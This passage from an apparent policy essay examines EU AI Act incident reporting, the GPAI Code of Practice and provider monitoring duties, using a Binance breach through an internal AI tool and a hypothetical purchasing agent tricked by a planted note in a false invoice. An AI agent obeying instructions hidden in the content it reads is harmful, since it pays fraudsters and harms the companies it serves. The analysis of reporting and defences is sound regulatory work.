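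The case is therefore better evidence of what an intruder can do with a company's AI tool than of an agent going wrong by itself. It also doesn't settle who was responsible, because Constantin doesn't say who made the model behind the tool or what permissions Binance had given it. If the tool had far more access than its job required, the main failing was probably Binance's. If it carried out commands that its maker had promised it would refuse, the maker would share the blame. Or the tool may have worked as designed and done for the attackers what it would have done for the engineer.

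A day after the theft, Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Compensating customers does not settle who was at fault. The incident report is Binance's account of its own failure, not a decision under the AI Act or any other law.

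### How an incident reaches the model provider

The authorities learned of the excavators' blind spots through petitions. The AI Act instead relies on companies to report serious incidents, with one procedure for high-risk systems and another for the most advanced models.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the national market surveillance authority once it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must also investigate, and the authority must take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. Gardhouse and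 colleagues note that the Act does not specifically require the provider to report its findings.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office. The Commission may intervene but does not have to.

The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter explains how to do this. A provider that signs the Code must identify its model's systemic risks, always considering four: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must then test the model, including as part of an agent with tools, and judge whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they are not, it must restrict the model or hold it back until better safeguards are in place.

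The provider continues monitoring after release by collecting incident reports and feedback from users. Commitment 9 of the Code requires the provider to investigate the causes of serious incidents and recommend what the authorities should do. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the Code by mid-2026, but Meta had refused.

Commitment 8 requires the provider to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, so that reports reach somebody who can act on them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

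The weak point in reporting is between the system provider and the model provider. The deployer of a high-risk system must tell the system provider about a risk, but the Act places no general duty on the system provider to tell the model provider. The model provider may therefore learn of an incident only if the system provider chooses to report it.

Proving the causal link is also hard with agents. The false payment could have resulted from the model being easy to deceive, from an email connection that dropped the sender's real address, or from the chain's high limit. Each company has its own records and can conclude in good faith that the main cause was elsewhere. Reed and colleagues add that rules can discourage careful monitoring, because it produces evidence against the company that does it.

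| Incident | Must the system provider report it? | Must the model provider report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A recruitment tool breaks the ban on discrimination | yes, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 | only if the model poses systemic risk and evidence links it to the harm |
| A hijacked agent shuts down part of a power grid | only if the agent is a high-risk system | only if the model poses systemic risk and evidence links it to the harm |
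| The purchasing agent pays the false invoice | no | probably not |
| The bank stops the false payment in time | no | no |

Neither route therefore covers ordinary losses from agents in everyday office work, near misses, or faults in a connected tool that affect only systems outside the high-risk category. Reporting every €18,400 invoice to the AI Office would make little sense, but hundreds of payments obtained with the same trick would be worth knowing about. Pooling existing reports, as Gardhouse and colleagues suggest, would not reveal this pattern, because nobody has to report the individual payments.

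### What a provider can do after release

Amada could not watch Peltitarvike's staff change the blades on the press brake, or repair the emergency stop from its factory in France. A provider that runs its model on its own computers can come close to doing both, because every request from the purchasing agent passes through those computers and the provider can update the model or cut off a customer at any time.

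Suppose the fraudster sends similar false invoices to 400 companies whose agents use the same model, and the trick works on one agent in fifty. Eight companies lose €18,400 each, or about €147,000 together. Each company sees one odd email at most, but the model provider processes all 400 emails and could notice the same note about a finance office recurring. It could then warn its customers and train the model to treat such notes with suspicion.

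This is a good reason to expect more of a provider after release than of a machine manufacturer after sale. EU liability law already treats control after the sale as a reason to keep a maker responsible. Reed and colleagues cite the principle that a party should be accountable when it has both knowledge and control, and a provider that hosts its model has some of each. But its knowledge is limited, because it sees the text of the invoice without knowing whether the flour supplier has changed banks. Under the current Code, the provider is expected to look for systemic risks, and everyday invoice fraud may never become one.

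Privacy is a serious objection to a wider duty. To find the false invoices, the provider would have to examine its customers' correspondence, including bank details, staff matters and trade secrets. The customers' employees and suppliers have not agreed to that. EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to use it for a defined purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that when several agents run on the same infrastructure, a single breach could expose information from all of them. A large store of monitoring records would create the same danger.

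The objection is strong against storing everything, but less so against a narrow check. A provider could scan requests automatically for known tricks, delete the harmless ones quickly and have a person read only those the scan flags. After a loss, the bakery chain could decide whether to send the full log. The scan would miss new kinds of fraud at first, but it would catch tricks that somebody had already reported, which is another reason to improve reporting.

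The deployer needs a stable product, so the provider should limit how freely it changes the model. The chain may have spent weeks testing the agent on old invoices, and if the provider then updates the model without notice, the chain will be using an agent it has not tested. An update that makes the model more cautious could leave genuine suppliers unpaid, and one that makes it more helpful could let false invoices through.

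A reasonable rule would treat urgent repairs differently from improvements. For an ordinary update, the provider could give notice and keep the old version available for some months so that the software company and the chain can repeat their tests. But if a flaw lets any stranger's email trigger a payment, the provider should fix it at once and tell its customers what it changed.

None of this works for a provider that publishes its model's weights, the parameters that anyone can download and run. The provider can issue a warning or a better version, but it cannot see who is still using the old one or make them replace it. The provider's duties have to apply mainly before publication, when it can still test the model as an agent and decide not to release it.

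Using published weights avoids both objections to monitoring. If the bakery chain runs a downloaded model on its own computers, its emails never reach the model provider, and the model changes only when the chain decides to change it. But the chain then has no supplier that could compare its false invoice with 399 others. A cloud company that runs the downloaded model for many customers could make the same comparison, so a duty to watch for known tricks could apply to whoever runs the model, whether or not they trained it.

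If the monitoring duty applied only to providers that host their own models, a provider could escape it by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid monitoring, but one that planned to publish anyway would have less reason to worry about what happens after publication. Stricter testing before publication would offset some of that advantage, although no test can cover every mailbox and bank account that people will later connect to the model.
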